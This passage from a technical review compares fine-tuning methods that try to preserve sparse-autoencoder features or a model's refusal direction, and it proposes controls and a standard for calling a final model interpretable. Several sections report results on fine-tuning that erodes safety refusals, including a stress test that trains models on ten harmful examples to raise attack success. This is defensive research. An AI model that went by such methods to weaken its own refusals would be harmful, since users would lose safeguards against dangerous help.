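Researchers who want to protect SAE features or a refusal direction have no annotated concepts to train against, so they use an earlier version of the model as the reference. They either penalize differences from that version or freeze the interpretable parts.

Some methods hold the whole activation fixed, while others fix the set of named features, a single direction or the dictionary itself. A label can still become inaccurate under any of these methods if it also depends on something the method lets change.

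### Penalizing all change

The simplest method ignores concepts altogether. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with an extra term in the loss, known as an L2 penalty:

λ‖Δr‖².

Here Δr is the difference between an image's final embedding in the fine-tuned model and its embedding in the original. This penalty kept CLIP's geometry almost intact while about a third of the active features changed.

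Overlap can fall this far without much change in the embedding because the SAE keeps only the 16 strongest features for each image. If the 16th feature has a value of 0.30 and the 17th has 0.29, a tiny shift can swap their ranks. Many of the lost features may have been close to this cutoff, in which case the image's main content survived. Their strengths would help show whether this happened.

The L2 penalty is also the same in every direction. It penalizes strengthening a "ladder" feature to recognize fire trucks as much as adding a meaningless vector of the same length, so it discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

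*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more selective penalty for language models, which still doesn't refer to any named concept. For each original weight matrix W₀, it finds the 768 strongest input directions V and output directions U, and adds

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

to the loss. This anchors the connections between the protected inputs and the protected outputs, and leaves all other connections free. After training on math problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.2% on math tests, compared with 37.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On tests of other abilities it averaged 53.4%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 54.1% before any. Training took 6% more GPU time. Protecting too many directions made it harder for the model to learn the task.

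This penalty would not prevent the chemistry homework problem. If "refusal" is a protected output direction and "weapons" is a protected input direction, the penalty anchors the link between them, but training can still link "refusal" to an unprotected input direction for chemistry without increasing the penalty.

### Penalizing change outside the named features

Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to allow changes in the strength of existing features while discouraging other changes. They train an SAE on the original CLIP embeddings and freeze it. For each training image, they then do the following:

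1. They compute the image's embedding in the original model and in the current one. The difference is Δr.
2. They pass both embeddings through the SAE. The difference between the two lists of feature values is Δs.
3. They compute a residual loss, ‖Δr − W_dΔs‖², where W_d contains the decoder directions. This is large when the change in features does not account for the change in the embedding.
4. They compute a feature-addition loss, which is the sum of the current values of all features that were inactive in the original model, divided by the size of the dictionary.

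Suppose the original model represents a fire truck with the features "red paint" at 3 and "ladder" at 2. If training raises "ladder" to 4 and the embedding moves by exactly twice the ladder direction, both losses are zero. If training also turns on a "beach" feature, the addition loss rises. The addition loss also discourages removals, because exactly 16 features are active for each image and a new feature always displaces an old one.

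The residual loss penalizes changes that the SAE can't describe with 16 features per image, which is a useful restriction. Morelli and colleagues say the loss keeps changes within the span of the dictionary, but the dictionary has 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space, so it almost certainly spans the whole space, and no change could fall outside it.

The table compares SAE-FT with other ways of fine-tuning the same model. The "shifted" column gives the average accuracy on four test sets whose pictures differ from the training photographs, such as sketches of the same kinds of object. The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and averaged weights come from earlier papers.

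| Model | ImageNet | Shifted | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 19% |
| Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 43% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 78% |

SAE-FT kept more features active than the L2 penalty did, with practically the same accuracy. Averaged weights did almost as well on the shifted images even though their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.65, so good accuracy on such images is not evidence that the old dictionary still fits.

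SAE-FT had a clearer advantage on wildlife camera photographs, where the original CLIP does badly and has to change more. At new locations, SAE-FT had an F1 score of 38.1 out of 100, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty and 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The standard deviation over three runs was 1.6.

It's doubtful that the accuracy came from protecting the right concepts. When Morelli and colleagues tried SAEs with four other combinations of dictionary size and number of active features, average accuracy on the shifted images fell to between 60.7% and 62.4%, well below the accuracy with the L2 penalty. They did not retune the penalty weights for these SAEs, which may explain part of the drop. A similar penalty based on 16 unnamed principal components reached 64.5%. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over simpler penalties is marginal and see the main benefit as control over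 which features change.

The evidence about the final model is mostly statistics and examples. The original CLIP mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner, with "schooner" as its strongest feature and "pirate ship" second. After SAE-FT, the order reversed and the model classified the picture correctly. The average cosine between the active features' directions and the text embedding of the correct class also rose from 0.058 to 0.086, compared with 0.071 with the L2 penalty. This fits the claim that training reweighted existing features. However, FVU and overlap are close to what the loss directly rewards, and nobody removed the "pirate ship" feature to see whether the model would go back to "schooner".

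### Anchoring the refusal direction

Someone who mainly cares about safety may want to protect just one concept. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose ProCon, a method that protects the refusal direction. They find this direction at each layer by comparing malicious instructions with benign ones, much as Nghiem and colleagues found their trait directions.

Du and colleagues first measured how ordinary fine-tuning changes the direction. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, and extracted the direction again at several points during the ten passes through the data. It drifted in every model, most sharply at the beginning, and the drift was already large after one pass. The drift tended to be greater in later layers in the two LLaMA models, and was greatest in the middle layers in Qwen2. They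 attribute the sharp early drift to the high initial loss, which causes large updates.

ProCon limits how far activations move along the original refusal direction r. The projection of an activation x is z = r·x, and the loss becomes

task loss + α × Σ|z_now − z_start|,

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the training answers. Everything perpendicular to r remains free. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models became somewhat safer and still learned the task. With α at 1 or 2, they became safer still but learned less.

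Because most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues added a warm-up. They first train with a strong constraint, then remove it and fine-tune as usual. The LLaMA models needed about four passes of warm-up and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 examples of safe behavior roughly halved the number of passes needed. In the table, "attacks" is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, averaged over six sets of requests, and "task" is accuracy on 500 reasoning problems.

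| Training | LLaMA2 attacks | LLaMA2 task | LLaMA3 attacks | LLaMA3 task | Qwen2 attacks | Qwen2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Constant light constraint | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| Warm-up | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
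| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

The warm-up made all three models much safer without visibly hurting task performance. With 500 test problems, differences of a point or so are noise. The safety examples also helped a lot, lowering the attack rate on LLaMA2 to 35.3% without any constraint. Du and colleagues give that comparison only for LLaMA2, so it's harder to say how much the constraint adds to the bottom row for the other two models.

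The warm-up result is encouraging for interpretable initialization, because even after ten further passes of unconstrained training, the refusal direction ended up closer to its original position than in models that never had a constraint. Keeping a light constraint after the warm-up had inconsistent effects. On LLaMA3, for example, the attack rate rose to 40.6% with one setting and fell to 35.1% with another. A starting direction may therefore need protection mainly while the loss is high.

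The penalty does not directly prevent the refusal direction from turning. Suppose malicious instructions have an average activation of (0, 1) and benign ones (0, 0), so the refusal direction is (0, 1). If training moves the malicious average to (1, 1), projections onto the old direction stay the same, so the penalty is zero. But the newly extracted direction is (0.71, 0.71), 45° from the old one. The lower drift in the trained models is therefore an empirical finding that the loss does not guarantee. However, Du and colleagues did not amplify or remove the direction in the trained models to check whether it still controls refusal.

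Refusal may also involve several directions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) freezes the model, trains small modules that edit its activations at chosen layers, and penalizes the part of each edit that lies inside a refusal subspace. By contrast, the SAILS constraint penalized whatever lay outside the chosen subspace. As a stress test, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 68% to 75% of the time on models trained with LoRA, compared with at most 3% on those trained with RefusalGuard.

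Here too, the penalty covers only part of what could change, because at each layer it applies only to the edit made there. An edit at layer 10 can lie entirely outside the refusal subspace and still alter the refusal component at layer 15, since the frozen layers in between mix directions.

### Freezing the dictionary

Freezing a dictionary keeps its directions from drifting. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma-2 chat models and an SAE for each, and trained only an adapter that turns SAE features up or down at one layer. The adapter computes a score for every feature from the current activation and shrinks each score towards zero by a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, a score of 3 becomes 2, a score of −3 becomes −2, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0. The decoder then converts the results into a vector, which is added to the activation.

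In LoRA terms, B is the whole dictionary and stays frozen, while training changes A and the thresholds. Every change the adapter makes is therefore a sum of labeled features, averaging 95 at a time in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on pairs of better and worse answers, then switched off its changes to whole groups of features. In the table, a higher loss means the model fits the preferences less well.

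| What they switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Ethics, safety and honesty features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

An intervention on the trained adapter showed that preference training had mostly taught it to change how answers look, rather than to strengthen honesty. Discoveries like this make an interpretable adapter worth having.

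The labels are less certain. A language model sorted the features into groups using their automatic descriptions, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate. Several of the features the 9B adapter amplified most, such as those for French instructions, medical statistics and software licenses, have no obvious connection to better answers. As in SAILS, the descriptions cover what activates a feature, not what it does when the adapter amplifies it. The rise in loss shows that the adapter relied on the style features, but not that each one affects style as its label suggests.

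A frozen dictionary might also lack something the task needs. In an example from *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks* (2025), the dictionary contains slow waves and the new task consists of fast ones. Adjusting only the coefficients fails, while changing the dictionary entries gives a perfect fit. But a large SAE is less limited than this toy dictionary. The SAE for the 9B model has roughly 16,000 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so combinations of them can probably produce almost any change in the activation. The 9B adapter also reached a lower preference loss than a fully fine-tuned model (2.46 against 2.74).

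In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark freeze the SAE and adapt the model around it. On the Gemma-2 models, training on only 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss caused by inserting the SAE.

They also tested the adapted model more thoroughly than most of the other studies did. On Gemma-2-2B, automatic descriptions of the features were as accurate after adaptation as before (0.830 and 0.832 on a scale from 0 to 1). This was worth checking because the test used adapters in every layer, which could have changed the activations reaching the SAE.

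They then amplified four features, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, in both versions of the model. Amplification raised the likelihood of text on the right subject more in the adapted model, by an extra 0.4 to 2.5 points on a scale where the original likelihoods ran from 0 to 100. It had little or no extra effect on unrelated text. These four labels still predicted what the features did in the final model.

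This is a favorable case, though, because the adapters learned to imitate the original model, so later layers had to keep responding to the features in much the same way. An adapter that learns a new task isn't trained to imitate the original model.

### Same direction, new effect

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows how much the effect of a frozen direction can change when later layers are trained. The method freezes the SAE and all the earlier layers, adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activation at one layer, and trains the later layers to write an explanation of that feature. Adding a "reputation" direction might make the original model write about somebody's good name, but after this training it should make the model describe the feature.

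The direction, the inputs that activate it and the SAE's reconstruction error at that layer are unchanged. Measuring only these would show no drift, even though the trained layers now use the direction in a completely different way. The change needn't be spread over many layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark got 88% of their improvement from an adapter in the single layer after the SAE.

SAE-FT has the same gap. Its losses keep the embedding close to the old features, but training also updates the classifier that reads the embedding. "Red paint" could start to raise or lower the classifier's score for fire trucks without affecting FVU or feature overlap. The feature would still detect red paint, but its old role would no longer explain the model's answers.

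Good behavior alone does not show that a direction kept its meaning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) preserves refusals without constraining any internal direction, by keeping the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related words close to that of a safe reference model. ProCon's attack rates could also have been low if refusal had moved elsewhere in the model, which is why the drift measurements matter.

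But an old direction can also remain useful after the model's behavior has changed. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the refusal direction from the original Llama-2-7b-chat and builds it into the weights of a version fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%, though results on the other safety measures were mixed. The direction went into the layer where refusal was easiest to find after fine-tuning, which can differ from the original layer. The later layers evidently still responded to the old direction, so weaker refusals after fine-tuning don't prove that the direction lost its meaning.

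But amplifying a direction can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction for its predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point about directions found with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Removing the direction during ordinary use is a better test of reliance. Ferrao and colleagues did this for groups of features, while Chen, Engels and Tegmark amplified single features. An adapter that has learned a new task would need both tests and new descriptions of its features, and none of these studies combines all three.

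### Disagreement about the cost

The penalties on CLIP improved accuracy, and ProCon's warm-up did not measurably reduce performance. RefusalGuard seems to reduce it more. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.4% with RefusalGuard and 70.5% with LoRA, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.0% with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri call the loss modest relative to the gain in safety.

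These results conflict with ProCon's less directly than they seem to. Du and colleagues measured how well a model learned the reasoning task it was training on. The RefusalGuard models had trained on ten harmful examples, so their math scores measure how much ability they kept. RefusalGuard also edits activations, whereas LoRA changes weights, and the comparison didn't include RefusalGuard without the penalty. Some or all of the nine or ten points could therefore come from the editing modules rather than from protecting refusal.

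The frozen dictionary of Ferrao and colleagues reduced performance by far the most. The 9B model's GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero, while full fine-tuning on the same objective gave 77.8%. In a general comparison of answer quality, its win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. On the 2B model, full fine-tuning also lowered the math score, from 53.5% to 4.4%, so the objective may be partly responsible there.

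Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values because nothing in the loss kept the model's outputs close to the original ones. When they trained a new 9B adapter that could not use style features, the math score recovered to 18.6% and the win rate to 5.6%. They present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a replacement for fine-tuning. Extreme values are also a problem for the labels, because an SAE's feature descriptions are based on features at their normal strengths.

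Chen, Engels and Tegmark found a smaller drop in performance when the computation had to pass through the SAE. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0% normally, 64.2% with the SAE inserted, and 65.7% with the SAE once the model had been adapted. The adapted model scored 68.8% without the SAE. Adaptation recovered about a quarter of the drop, and most of the rest came from replacing the true activations with reconstructions. SAE-FT avoids this drop because it uses the SAE only during training, but its finished model can also use information that the SAE does not reconstruct.

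## Comparisons with meaningless starts

Suppose the engineers test their trained adapter and find accurate descriptions for 12 of its 16 columns. That would be a good result, but it wouldn't show that the interpretable start contributed to it. To find out, they could train a second adapter that starts from random columns but is otherwise identical, then run the same test on it. If they also find accurate descriptions for 12 of its columns, the test provides no evidence that the interpretable start helped.

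The control could pass for two reasons. Training might have given the random columns a meaning, much as training without a concept loss made Espinosa Zarlenga's arbitrarily chosen neurons respond to intervention. Both adapters would then be interpretable, and the interpretable initialization would be unnecessary. Or the test might be so easy that meaningless columns pass it, in which case the test would be weak evidence about the first adapter too. Freezing the random parts helps to separate these explanations because frozen parts can't learn.

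### Good reconstruction without the true features

SAILS takes its directions from an SAE, so the SAE needs its own control. Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data built from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Each SAE had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

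In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The four SAEs each explained 71% of the variance. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Those three could still reconstruct the data well partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity in it.

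It can't be the whole explanation, though. When all features were equally common, the same three types still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible.

Real features are correlated and these were independent, so the percentages don't carry over to the SAEs for Gemma. But the result is a problem for the recovery theorem behind SAILS. At rank 16, the theorem's bound fails once decoder directions lie 0.25 or more from the true ones, even in the best case. For vectors of length 1, the bound therefore requires a cosine of about 0.97 or higher for every relevant feature, but good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee even 0.8.

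### Frozen dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three controls. They trained the SAEs and the controls on the same 500 million tokens.

- In the frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, a fixed random pattern determines what activates each feature. Training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder direction.
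- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but whenever one falls below a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, the training procedure moves it back to that limit.

The description test is a version of detection scoring that uses GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. The probing test picks the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that feature alone detects the concept. The editing test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still treating its language as French.

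The published summary makes the controls look nearly as good as trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different controls, as the results for one SAE type show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
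| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each setting had only three runs, so the other comparisons don't show that the controls did equally well.

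An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages whether the target fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same type. The scores at the later Gemma layer all fell between 0.49 and 0.52. Only the results for the layer in the table, where the trained SAE scores well above 0.5, are very informative. At that layer, the soft-frozen SAE edited as well as the trained one.

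The description scores are harder to interpret. The soft-frozen SAE in the table scored 0.88, but its encoder was free to learn, and the descriptions are of what activates a feature. A feature could therefore have a correct description because it learned to detect text about deadlines, even if its decoder direction is still nearly random. The frozen encoder is a fairer control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The descriptions therefore do reflect some learning, but they are not evidence that the decoder directions, which are what SAILS copies, mean anything.

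### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary concept lies within that angle of any of 73,728 random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly random directions with tiny adjustments.

But the adjustments needn't be tiny. Let r be a random starting direction and f a concept direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the constraint permits it, yet its cosine with f is 0.6. The best match to f among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen dictionary can thus learn much about real concepts, so its success doesn't prove that meaningless directions suffice. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the learned part can still have a length of 0.31,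 and one-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

Small drift is weak evidence that a column has kept its meaning. If a column starts as "refusal" and ends at a cosine of 0.8 with its start, it can contain a component of length 0.6 that points towards legal advice. Someone who measured only the angle might conclude that the column still meant refusal. The SAILS subspaces turned by 41° to 54° on average, which is more than the soft-frozen design allows a direction to turn.

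Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because they suspected lazy training. After 5% of training, one SAE had nearly reached its final reconstruction quality while most of its directions were still close to their random starts. But *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) found a median cosine of only 0.231 (about 77°) between the initial and final directions of a freely trained SAE on the same model, so SAE directions don't always stay near their starts.

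Noël also switched features off one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed, relative to the size of the intervention. Features in the trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of features in an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of soft-frozen ones. In closer comparisons on matched features, the ratio of trained to soft-frozen effects was 1.11 with a limit of 0.8, which is compatible with no difference, and 1.36 with a limit of 0.9. Most of the advantage over an untrained SAE therefore seems to come from learning when to use a direction, though learning the direction itself probably adds something.

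### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features.

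Trained and random models had largely overlapping scores on the fuzzing test of these descriptions. As a check, the researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. Its scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores, but a model doesn't need to have learned anything to do well on it.

A random network still receives a distinct vector for each word, which may be enough to produce features that are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. A label such as "the word *weapon*" could be accurate for such a feature but give no information about how the model handles dangerous requests.

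Defenders of SAEs mostly accept the results but dispute their implications. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the findings of Heap and colleagues valid but attributed them partly to the procedure for generating and scoring descriptions. There is also some contrary evidence. Earlier researchers found that description scores did distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones, and that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Even among the Pythia models, the smallest ones scored relatively low with random weights.

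A related reply is that the benchmarks are at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and found that two should not be used at all, and that the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their own results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. This is a reasonable defense of SAEs as a research program, but it doesn't help anyone who has relied on those tests to call a particular direction meaningful.

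Another objection is that SAEs may capture concepts through groups of features, even if single features capture them poorly. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the best frozen SAE came within 3% to 8% of the trained one when the probe could use five features. However, the soft-frozen SAE in the table fell further behind the trained one with five features than with one. The objection matters for SAILS because SAILS uses the space spanned by many features, which could be about right even if most of the individual directions were wrong.

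### Random words as concepts

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem. Researchers had noticed that CLIP-based bottlenecks with randomly chosen concepts can be almost as accurate as ones with carefully chosen concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose an image model represents each image by d numbers, and a bottleneck turns these into k "concept scores" using random weights that nobody trains. A linear classifier on the scores can then imitate any linear classifier on the original numbers with an expected squared error of at most

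λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Here w holds the weights of the classifier to imitate, and λ_max is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. If there are at least as many random scores as original numbers, the final layer can undo the mixing. The scores then hold all the information in the original representation, regardless of their names.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit each class to an average of five concepts, which makes a random layer's outputs much less useful for classification. On CIFAR-10, an untrained random layer reached 67.55% accuracy under this limit, compared with 84.05% for LF-CBM and 88.55% for their own model. On bird species, using an image network other than CLIP, the random layer reached 68.91%, while LF-CBM, whose layer has named concepts, reached 53.51%.

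That control used random numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) instead used phrases from a dictionary, in a bottleneck that takes its scores directly from CLIP, as LaBo does. The paper compared the results with LaBo's, which gets relevant concepts from a language model.

| Task | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% |
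| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% |
| Bird species | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% |

The relevant concepts helped a lot with birds but added less than 3 points on the three tasks with everyday objects. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost no evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts in line with their names. In an example from Wang and Paschke, a flat bottleneck recognized a cat partly from "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

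They propose reporting the relative gain in accuracy over random phrases, and they designed a tree-shaped bottleneck that raises this gain on CIFAR-10 from 1.9% to 19.8%. The gain rises almost entirely because the tree does worse with random phrases (76.46%). Its accuracy with relevant concepts (91.59%) is only slightly higher than LaBo's. Accuracy is still a better test of the concepts in the tree, because the tree can't do well without relevant ones. But individual concepts can be wrong. The tree identified a belted kingfisher partly by "orange streaks" that the bird didn't have.

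When training uses concept labels, shuffling them gives a closer control. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes retraining each model after randomly reassigning every image's full set of concept labels to another image. This preserves how often concepts occur, both individually and together, but the labels no longer describe the images. If the retrained model still classifies well, it must be getting information about the classes some other way.

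### The control that SAILS lacks

Wang and colleagues ran no comparison that changes only the meaning of the starting columns. The simplest control would fill B with 16 random perpendicular vectors of the same length as the SAILS columns, and keep the layers, the data and the random values in A the same. The conserved quantity BᵀB − AAᵀ would then have the same starting value in both runs, so the lengths of the columns and the angles between them could not explain any difference in the results.

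Random directions differ from SAE directions in more than meaning, though, because most of them largely miss the part of the space where activations are concentrated. In the frozen-decoder experiment, drawing the random directions from the same overall distribution as real activations raised the explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570. A fair test of SAILS therefore needs several controls:

| Starting columns of B | What it would mean if they did as well as SAILS |
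|---|---|
| Random perpendicular directions | A start of the right size is enough |
| Random directions distributed like real activations | It is enough to start where the model is active |
| SAE directions for unrelated concepts, such as cooking and sport | Any SAE directions will do |
| Main directions of difference between safe and unsafe activations, without an SAE | The directions must be relevant to safety, but nobody needs to be able to read them |

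For the unrelated concepts, such as cooking, the engineers could choose features that are equally common in safe and unsafe text, match their number and frequency to the SAILS features, and process them with the same PCA. The control with unnamed safety directions is important because a direction can be useful even if people can't interpret it. If SAILS beat the cooking directions but only tied with the unnamed safety directions, the SAE would have found a good starting point, but its labels would have added nothing to the safety score.

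The engineers should also relabel the columns of every trained adapter and compare the effects of removing them, measured on the same words in the same prompts. When Noël compared six SAEs with the same random start, any two agreed only 13.9% of the time on where a feature was most active. Much of the apparent disagreement about a feature's effect disappeared once the measurements used the same positions.

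Until someone runs these controls, we can only roughly estimate from the published numbers how much the meaning contributes. On Gemma-2-2B, SAILS had a safety rate 9.2 points higher than plain LoRA. O-LoRA, which uses unnamed perpendicular directions, was 3.4 points higher than plain LoRA, so structure without meaning may account for about that much of the gain. A nonzero B alone seems unlikely to explain much more, since the reverse start that Zhu and colleagues tried made almost no difference, although their tasks did not involve safety.

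The choice of layers could matter more. When Wang and colleagues put SAILS adapters in all 26 layers instead of four, the safety rate fell to 92.4%. Plain LoRA's parameter count suggests that it may have had adapters in every layer, and the same could be true of O-LoRA. If so, the fair comparison is 92.4% with SAE directions against 91.0% without them. The main safety rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests only 500 test prompts, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. If O-LoRA used the same four layers as SAILS, the choice of layers explains none of the 5.8-point gap between them. So the SAE directions probably contributed between almost nothing and about 6 of the 9.2 points. Their relevance to safety could account for all of that, even if their interpretability had no effect.

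## What should count as an interpretable final model

Even with all of these controls, the engineers could disagree about whether to call their adapter interpretable, because the word has no agreed meaning. The standard proposed below replaces the word with five claims, each of which a particular result could refute. It combines criteria that researchers already use for SAEs, adapters and concept bottlenecks, but nobody has adopted it as a whole.

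| Claim | Test | Comparison | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the starting components were interpretable | Score their labels and intervene on them in the original model | Random directions distributed like real activations | The random directions do as well |
| Distance: the components stayed near their start | Measure the angle of every column and row, over several seeds | The angles expected by chance and those in runs with meaningless starts | A labeled component turns further than a limit set beforehand |
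| Labels: the labels are right for the final model | Get fresh descriptions from someone who doesn't know the old labels | Shuffled labels and rotated columns | The old labels fit no better than shuffled ones |
| Causes: the labeled components affect behavior as their labels predict | Write down predictions, then remove and amplify components in the final model | The same predictions, tested on other components | The predictions fail, or hold just as often for other components |
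| Coverage: the labeled components account for a stated share of the behavior | Remove everything unlabeled and measure what is left | Random sets of equally many components | The share is below the stated figure |

The claims are ordered by how much a user learns from them about the final model, but they don't all depend on each other. An adapter can fail on distance and still pass on labels, causes and coverage once someone relabels it. But coverage means little unless the labels are right and the components have the effects the labels predict.

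### Running the tests

The comparisons are necessary because tests of interpretability can give good results when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a small language model, when its weights were random. A simple classifier trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

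The paper recommends random rotations of a representation as one control, and an adapter allows an especially clean version. The engineers can rotate the trained columns of B without changing the adapter's output, then describe the rotated columns too. If those descriptions are equally good, there was nothing special about the original columns. This test needs no new training. Twenty rotations are enough for the usual 5% significance level, because if the original columns get better descriptions than all twenty rotated versions, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

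Comparing against a matched meaningless start requires new training, and results from single runs can be misleading. If the type of start made no difference, three adapters with named starts would all beat three with random starts 1 time in 20 by chance. With five of each, this would happen 1 time in 252.

The engineers should choose their measure of distance before training. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a geometric argument is only as predictive as the quantity it is based on, and that different quantities lead to different predictions. In the CLIP experiments of Morelli and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning replaced about four fifths of each image's active features but hardly changed the features' entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread among them (2.63 before and 2.67 after). Someone who chose the measure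 after training could have reported the entropy and concluded that little had changed.

The spread over seeds matters too. Wang and colleagues report one average angle per model and setting, so we can't tell whether the differences between models are due to chance. For drift, it is too weak a standard that a column be closer to its starting direction than a random one would be. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. A column that has turned by 80° is therefore still clearly related to its starting direction, even though only 3% of its squared length lies along that direction.

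The engineers could get new descriptions using the detection scoring of Korznikov and colleagues, with up to 15 passages for writing each description and 100 for testing it. Each adapter component needs this twice, once for its row of A and once for its column of B. For the column, the passages would be texts the model wrote while steered along that column. The describer shouldn't know the old labels, because a person who knows that a column began as "refusal" will probably find refusals in it.

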